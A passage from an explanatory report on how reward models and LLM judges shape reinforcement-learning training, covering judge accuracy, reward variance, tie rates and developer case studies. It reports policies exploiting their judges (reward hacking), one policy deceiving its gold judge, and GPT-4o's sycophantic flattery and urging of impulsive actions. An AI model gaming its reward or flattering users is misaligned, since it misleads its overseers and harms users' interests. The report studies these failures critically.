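| Focus | They answer a slightly different prompt | The team altered the prompt on purpose |
| Ties | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | By hand |

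The prompts in the last domain are like "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 5.0 for red, 4.6 for green and 2.0 for brown would pass, because the gap of 2.6 is larger than the spread of 0.4.

Nearly all the wrong answers in this benchmark have a definite fault. A judge that assigns rewards to lists of career ideas mostly has to compare lists with no definite fault, so a high benchmark score is only indirect evidence that it can compare them well.

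Skywork-V2, the scalar reward model in RLLM's experiments, led the 2025 results with 84.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5. But when Whitehouse and colleagues trained a policy on maths, Skywork-V2 helped it less than an untrained judge that was only slightly better than guessing.

### Picking answers and training on them

Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark also picked better answers to coding and maths problems. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but they call the benchmark only a helpful signal for PPO training. They also warn that a policy can end up much worse if its reward model comes from a different lineage of models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*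 (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies after training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this difference. It proves that a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

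### Why a less accurate scorer can teach more

Suppose a policy writes four lists of career ideas, labeled A to D from best to worst, and two scorers rate each list from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented.

| List | Accurate scorer | Difference from mean | Rough scorer | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.03 | +0.015 | 9 | +2.5 |
| B | 7.02 | +0.005 | 6 | −0.5 |
| C | 7.01 | −0.005 | 7 | +0.5 |
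| D | 7.00 | −0.015 | 4 | −2.5 |

The accurate scorer ranks all six pairs correctly, while the rough scorer gets one wrong by putting C above B. But if the training algorithm uses the differences from the mean without rescaling them, the rough scorer pushes the policy towards A and away from D about 167 times as hard. The accurate scorer may use the rest of its scale for answers that this policy never writes, such as gibberish.

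Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a rollout's reward and the mean reward for its prompt. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of true reward is at least proportional to

Var^(−1/3)

where Var is the average reward variance at the start of training. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time, however accurate the scorer is. The variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer, so the best scorer for one policy may be a slow teacher for another.

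They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other models. They also made a scorer that ranks every pair as ArmoRM does but with smaller gaps between the scores. The table shows three of the five reward models.

| Scorer | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
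|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the scorers, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed scorer, which the team built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward.

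The advantage of an inaccurate reward model is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the reward models and sometimes fell, because policies exploited the models' errors. Reward variance affects how fast a policy changes, and accuracy affects whether it keeps improving.

These experiments used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would undo much of the squeezing, but it could not separate answers with identical scores.

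### What tied rewards cost

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, counted identical scores during training with rubrics. In their example, six of the eight rollouts for a prompt get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six equal rewards make 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%.

These rewards have a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. GRPO therefore gives an advantage of +0.47 to each of the six tied answers, −0.28 to the answer with reward 0.6, and −2.56 to the answer with reward 0. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer, but not which of the six tied answers is best.

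A judge that marks each criterion as true or false produces many such ties. If a criterion requires all five ideas in a list to be about the reader's career, a list with three career ideas and a list with four both fail. A judge that rates the criterion from 0 to 10 could give them 6 and 8. If the criterion carries half the rubric's weight, this would make their rewards differ by 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two formats by training two small Qwen policies on medical and on science prompts, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results on two test sets per subject. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They led to higher test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, a result at least that favorable being expected by chance about a quarter of the time. Ratings led to higher scores in seven of the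 eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of the eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were nevertheless less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four of its combinations, judged against labels from three stronger models. But the two accuracies measure different things, so this is not clear evidence that a less accurate judge can train a better model. A wrong true-or-false verdict counts as a complete miss, while a rating of 7 where the stronger models average 8 counts as 90% right.

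A judge that produces more ties also doesn't necessarily train a worse model. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only verdicts, the tie rate for one policy on medical prompts rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and 38.8% of groups had eight identical rewards, so they provided no training signal. The policy still scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge wrote an explanation first. Losing those groups apparently made no difference over a run of this length.

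### Verdict before critique

Judges that write out their reasons usually do so before giving a verdict, so that the reasons can inform it. Zhang and colleagues also had the judge give its verdict first and then a short critique. Policies trained this way had the best or joint best score in all eight comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter judge and in four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B.

Their explanation is that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. A critique written after the verdict can't affect it, for better or worse, because a language model generates text in order. For a judge that does no reasoning beforehand, asking for a critique afterwards should therefore be no better than asking for a verdict alone. Yet with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the policies did better when it was asked for a critique afterwards in seven comparisons and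 tied in one. The wording of the instructions may have helped, or the differences, mostly of one or two points, may be partly due to chance.

Marking the whole rubric in one call is cheaper than making a separate call for each criterion, but it lowered the judges' accuracy in seven of eight combinations. It also produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons, so lower accuracy was loosely associated with worse training results in this case.

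### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

RLLM's maths experiments allow a more direct comparison, because a program measured the policy's progress using an answer key. Whitehouse and colleagues tested each judge on held-out answers, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 35.2 on five maths competitions before training. Some judges could see the correct answer to each training problem.

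| Judge | Accuracy without the answer | Policy's average | Accuracy with the answer | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 56.6% | 38.8 | 70.6% | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 56.9% | 37.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 70.3% | 41.9 | 87.1% | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 81.1% | 43.4 | 92.4% | 43.2 |

Among judges that weren't shown the answer, accuracy and the policy's average broadly rise together. Training the larger judge raised its accuracy by about 11 points and the policy's average by 1.5. Showing the answer to the 32-billion-parameter judges (right-hand columns) raised their accuracy by 17 and 11 points, but the policies did no better. Perhaps other limits, such as the policy's own ability, matter more once a judge is right about 70–80% of the time. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the 1.5-point gain may be partly due to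 chance.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics. Nobody has made the same table for essays, which have no answer key for measuring the judge's accuracy or the policy's progress.

The judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on held-out answers from those models, but they taught Qwen3-1.7B slightly worse than the untrained judge did. A benchmark made of such answers would have recorded an improvement that was useless for this policy. In Razin and colleagues' table, the reward model that was most accurate on other models' answers, at 76.2%, was the least accurate on the policy's own, at 58.7%. They report that such reward models taught poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

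A developer who wants to test a judge without using much compute should use answers from the policy the judge will train. But the results go out of date as the policy's answers change during training.

### The gap between judge and policy

In RLLM's table, training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy it trained did a point worse. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the policy, which they call the generator–verifier gap. Here the judge and the policy started as the same model, so if the policy gets a problem wrong because it can't do the mathematics, the judge can't either, and an "incorrect" label doesn't show where the mistake is. The 32-billion-parameter model could often work out the solution, so it could learn from the same kind of label.

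Some gains don't require the gap, since the untrained small judge had already improved a policy built from the same model by 3.6 points. Judge size alone doesn't determine the result either. Untrained GPT-OSS-120B, nearly four times as large as the 32-billion-parameter judge, brought the policy to 41.3, a lower score than the policy reached with either version of the 32-billion-parameter judge. On a separate physics test, the untrained small judge produced a slightly better policy than the untrained large one (17.8 against 16.5).

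### Reasoning judges as teachers of story writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared judges' accuracy with training results on a task that has no answer key. They started from LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories labelled by which story got more votes. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of other pairs. This model, the gold judge, then relabelled a second set of pairs, which the team used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges to imitate the gold verdicts, and trained the reasoning judges through GRPO with a reward for reaching the gold verdict.

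The policies, also Qwen3 models, then learned by online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two new stories per prompt and the judge compares them in both orders. The program drops the pair if the verdicts cancel out, and otherwise makes the preferred story more likely. The gold judge later compared stories from different points in training, and the team turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. A model with a lead of d points should win with probability

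1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, but the policies trained with them mostly did worse. The table shows how far the policy trained with the answer-only judge led the one trained with the reasoning judge, comparing each at its peak.

| Policy | Judge | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
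|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge does better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals account for variation from the choice of comparisons but not between training runs.

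The team also tracked the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge more closely, using a separate set of ratings on a different scale. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the reasoning judge at 803, which implies a 71% win rate for the first. The second policy peaked at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same period, its own judge's ratings rose throughout, from 1,808 to 1,972, which is the usual sign that a policy is exploiting its judge. Single ratings are noisy, though. The same policy was still at 577 ten steps before the end, and a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 over those ten steps.

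Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even beyond the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak scores of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did best, with a peak of 1,507 against 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter judge. In a curve fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of the judge's size adds about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges.

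Another experiment compared two versions of the same reasoning judge. The version saved after 250 steps of judge training matched 79.2% of gold labels and trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which matched 82.3%.

### How far to trust the October result

The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share more tendencies with the answer-only judges than with the reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the worse results. Raychev and colleagues state both limits.

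They also had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the peaks. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy 42 times, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. They call this inconclusive, but it seems more damaging because the win rates are well below those implied by the gold judge's ratings. With the 4-billion-parameter judges, the 135-point lead in the gold ratings implies a win rate of about 68%, but Qwen3-235B gave 17 wins out of 40, with an interval that reaches only 57.8%. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the gold ratings imply about 82%, and Qwen3-235B gave 25 out of 40. Some drop is expected because the gold judge's ratings determined which peaks were compared, but a good part of the advantage probably reflects the gold judge's own preferences.

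Another reason for doubt is the repetition in the stories. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line. This would bother someone who read ten of the stories, even if it might not matter in a single one.

### Why the March and October studies disagree

Liu and colleagues had found the opposite in March 2026. Their gold judge gave very high scores to policies trained with reasoning judges, although at least one of those policies had learned to deceive it. Policies trained with answer-only judges collapsed. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

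| | Liu and colleagues, March | Raychev and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General instructions | Stories |
| Gold judge | GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Source of the gold judge's standard | A written prompt | Votes on Reddit |
| How reasoning judges learned | Imitating the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts alone |
| What the judge scored | Mostly single answers | Pairs, in both orders |
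| How policies learned | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues' policies also exploited the reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, a method close to the October recipe. Both studies are therefore evidence against reasoning judges that have learned only from verdicts.

The two studies' results still differ on answer-only judges, which failed badly in March and held up well in October. In both studies, policies scored higher when their training judge worked the way the gold judge did. The best training judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning in one study and were answer-only, like the gold judge, in the other. The simplest explanation is that a policy's gold score depends heavily on how closely its training judge resembles the gold judge, including its flaws. The shorter runs in October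 may also have mattered, since Liu and colleagues' scores rose sharply only after 700 steps or more.

A first test needs no new training. Raychev and colleagues kept their policies' stories, so a reasoning judge from another model family could compare them again, and an answer-only judge could compare the answers from March again. If the ranking flips each time the gold judge changes format, resemblance is the likely cause. A fuller experiment would train answer-only and reasoning judges on the same labels from each kind of gold judge, and train all the policies with one algorithm.

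To find out which policy people prefer, readers would have to compare the outputs directly, from several points in training, because neither test would show this. About 200 comparisons per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference, and making them would take far less work than labelling the data for a reward model.

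## What developers report from deployed models

Most of the experiments so far trained small policies for research. Several developers have also used judges and rubrics to train models they released publicly, and their technical reports describe these rewards, usually in a paragraph or two.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs against rubrics, and ranked them. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this a self-critique rubric reward.

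Some of the criteria, such as being clear, staying relevant and avoiding flattery, applied to every request. To prevent reward hacking, an answer could not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was a good answer. The second rule blocks the kind of self-praise that Wang, Hao and colleagues' policy learned when their judge gave a bonus for it. Human annotators wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of request.

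Human data also entered earlier, when Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with K2's own answers to prompts that a rule could check. Gao and colleagues had suggested retraining the scorer as the policy changes, but Moonshot's fresh labels covered only the checkable tasks. Moonshot expects the judge's improvement on these tasks to carry over to subjective ones. Practice at recognising wrong solutions may well make a judge more careful, but whether it helps the judge choose between two sensible lists of career ideas is less clear.

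Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward direct answers. The developer wrote this preference for a confident tone into the criteria, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would have rewarded it.

The finished K2 model had a win rate of 54.5% on Arena-Hard v2.0's hard prompts and 85.0% on creative writing. Such scores are weak evidence by themselves, since Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy scored as well on creative writing with output that deceived the judge. Human votes are more convincing, and in July 2025 K2 ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind votes.

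For K2.5, Moonshot extended the method from chat to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artefacts. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes using judges in addition to checkable rewards. For example, a test can establish that a program runs, while the judge scores qualities such as detail or appearance. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one, but this can't help with flaws that the judge misses under every rubric. The report's main benchmarks include no test of creative writing or personal advice, so they provide little evidence about the tasks that most need a judge.

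### DeepSeek's move away from scalar reward models

DeepSeek has changed its reward for general requests several times.

| Model | Reward on general requests |
|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | V3's own judgements, combined by voting |
| R1 (2025) | A scalar reward model fitted to V3's judgements |
| V3.2 (2025) | A judge with separate rubrics for each prompt |
| V4 (2026) | The policy itself as judge, with rubrics and training in judging |

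The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) justified the first of these with a test of V3's accuracy as a judge. V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o in the comparison, and 89.6 when it took a majority of six votes. Voting raised its score on reasoning from 84.3 to 89.2 but did not change its score on ordinary chat, which was already 96.9 and had little room to improve. The test therefore supports voting mainly for answers with definite errors.

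*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of GRPO training that covered reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. Rules determined the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, while a judge scored responses to general requests using rubrics specific to each prompt. DeepSeek also used rubrics for its search agent. For this, DeepSeek mixed questions that had known answers with ordinary requests for which searching was useful, and a judge scored the answers on several aspects of quality. The aim was to reward practical helpfulness as well as factual accuracy.

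Like Dr. GRPO, both V3.2 and K2.5 omit the division by the standard deviation, so small differences between a judge's scores produce only small updates.

For V4, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges answers to hard-to-verify prompts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and better performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no figures with the claim.

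RLLM's judge for open-ended prompts also started as the same model as the policy, but it stayed fixed while the policy changed. A judge that improves along with the policy might catch new ways of exploiting the reward, but it would also share the policy's factual errors. The human annotations are the main outside check on these errors, and covering the mistakes the model makes matters more than the number of annotations.

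V4's last training stage involved no judge. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each for its own domain, and then trained one final model to imitate them all. The final model writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists by minimising

Σ wᵢ · KL( π ‖ πᵢ )

where π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but the specialists replace the reference model and there is no reward term. The released model therefore learned from its judge at second hand. If a specialist had picked up a bad habit by exploiting its judge, the final model would tend to copy that too.

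In DeepSeek's own evaluations of Chinese writing, V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% to 34.1% on everyday writing tasks. On creative writing, it won 77.5% of comparisons on quality and 60.0% on following the instructions. But on the most demanding prompts, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9% to 52.0%.

DeepSeek also had people compare V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had written which answer. V4-Pro won or tied on 63%, but with so few tasks, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, and the figure doesn't separate wins from ties. *DeepSeek-V4* praises the model's depth and unprompted insights, but notes that it sometimes missed formatting requirements and was weaker at condensing long material into a short summary. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-trained policy had likewise produced more complete but less concise answers.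 Rubric training may have had the same effect on V4, but the model had many other influences.

### Qwen3's mixture of rewards

Many of the experiments described earlier used Alibaba's Qwen3 models as policies and judges. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) introduces these models, which have 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Their final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

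*How Qwen3 Achieves Multi-Stage Pretraining, Long-Context, and Thought-Controlled RL*, an outside explainer on besthub.dev, describes three sources of reward in Qwen3's training. Rules checked whether answers followed formats and explicit instructions. When a reference answer was available, an older 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored Qwen3's answer against it. When there was no reference, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences gave the score. Training on requests without a reference, which would include much advice and fiction, therefore still depended on something close to classical RLHF.

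In RLLM, Whitehouse and colleagues trained their small judge without human preferences, but it had probably learned from them indirectly. The smaller Qwen3 models, including the 1.7-billion-parameter one, learned by imitating larger Qwen3 models that had been trained on such preferences. The judge's success against Skywork-V2 is evidence that a developer can do without a separate reward model at this later stage of training, but it doesn't show that human preferences were unnecessary from the start.

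### Why these reports can't isolate the reward

K2, K2.5, V3.2 and V4 show that judges and rubrics can be part of training very large, widely used models without ruining them. This was not obvious from the simulations, in which small policies often exploited their judges within a few hundred steps. But this doesn't show that the judge made these models better than a scalar reward model would have.

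Between V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek changed the judge, but it also increased the parameter count from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion in the larger version, altered the architecture, and replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with imitation of specialist models. Any of these changes could have improved the writing. The comparison with Gemini is even harder to interpret, because the two models come from different developers and differ in many more ways.

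DeepSeek has run a cleaner comparison, though it tested a change in architecture rather than a reward. Before V3.2, it released an experimental version with a new attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another, and the same post-training strategy as the previous model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the two models had closely matched ratings from human voters on Chatbot Arena in November 2025. Since the post-training was the same, the match is evidence that the new mechanism did no harm. A developer could test a reward the same way, by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the scorer. This would be expensive at DeepSeek's scale, though a developer that releases a new version every few months already pays for most of the training.

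Outsiders can't run the test because they lack the data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much developers disclose, gives Alibaba a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired its data, and names the Qwen3 report as the most relevant document. Moonshot published K2's general rubrics, so readers can see the preference for confident answers. But outsiders can't check what else a model was rewarded for without the prompt-specific rubrics and the preference data.

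Developers also choose which results to publish. Reports of failures are rarer but can be more useful, because a developer investigating a fault has reason to examine each reward separately.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

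OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user says they will resign tomorrow, and the policy writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward but lower on the thumbs signal. The last three columns give the combined reward when the thumbs signal has 0%, 20% or 40% of the weight.

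| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs signal | No weight | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher, but once the weight passes one-third, the flattering answer overtakes it and training starts to favour flattery. Two signals with a weight of 0.2 each, if both slightly favoured agreeable answers, would have the same effect as one with a weight of 0.4. A developer who tested them one at a time would see nothing wrong. This fits OpenAI's account that each change had looked beneficial individually.

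The signal came from people's real reactions, so replacing a language-model judge with human feedback would not have prevented this failure. But a click is a narrow kind of feedback. A ChatGPT user rates one answer about their own life immediately, before finding out whether the advice was good, whereas InstructGPT's contractors compared several answers to someone else's prompt. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

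Errors in predicting user feedback may have added to the problem. Users don't click feedback buttons on training rollouts, so a model presumably had to predict their reactions, and a policy can exploit such a model's errors. OpenAI does not describe this step. It also does not say whether the primary signal came from human labels, an AI judge or both, so the case can't be used to rank RLHF against RLAIF.

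The evidence about the cause is also limited. The update included changes to memory and newer data as well, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe calls any use of thumbs-up data risky and believes this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on it. But OpenAI's first account says it generally uses such signals to teach its models, so the way it used them may have been the new part.

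### Why the tests approved it

OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers, and how much people use the product, so this one relied partly on the same kind of user reaction that the new reward had trained the model to produce. The same problem arises when the training judge and the evaluating judge are related models.

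Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Other changes included more weight on hands-on testing and a trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better target in principle but slower to measure and harder to connect to any single answer.

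### A reward that liked goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a reward. After it launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that no evaluation score fell and no training measure jumped. When OpenAI looked into users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins and gremlins asked to include them in the check.

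A goblin in a single answer is harmless and may even be charming. The fault appears only across many answers, as with the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

After GPT-5.4, the company found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

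To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is stronger evidence than in the GPT-4o case, because it concerns one identified reward and holds the task constant. It still doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the scores, since answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature words and scoring the answers again. It does not say whether the reward came from a scalar reward model or from a judge with written instructions.

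The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread. During training, goblins became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion as with them. Yue and Vance had found that a small policy carries a rewarded preference about form over to new questions, and here the same thing seems to have happened in a product with a very large audience. The company also describes a feedback loop, in which it reused model-written answers as examples for later models to imitate. Many examples in GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins or gremlins, and the investigators found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

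OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.
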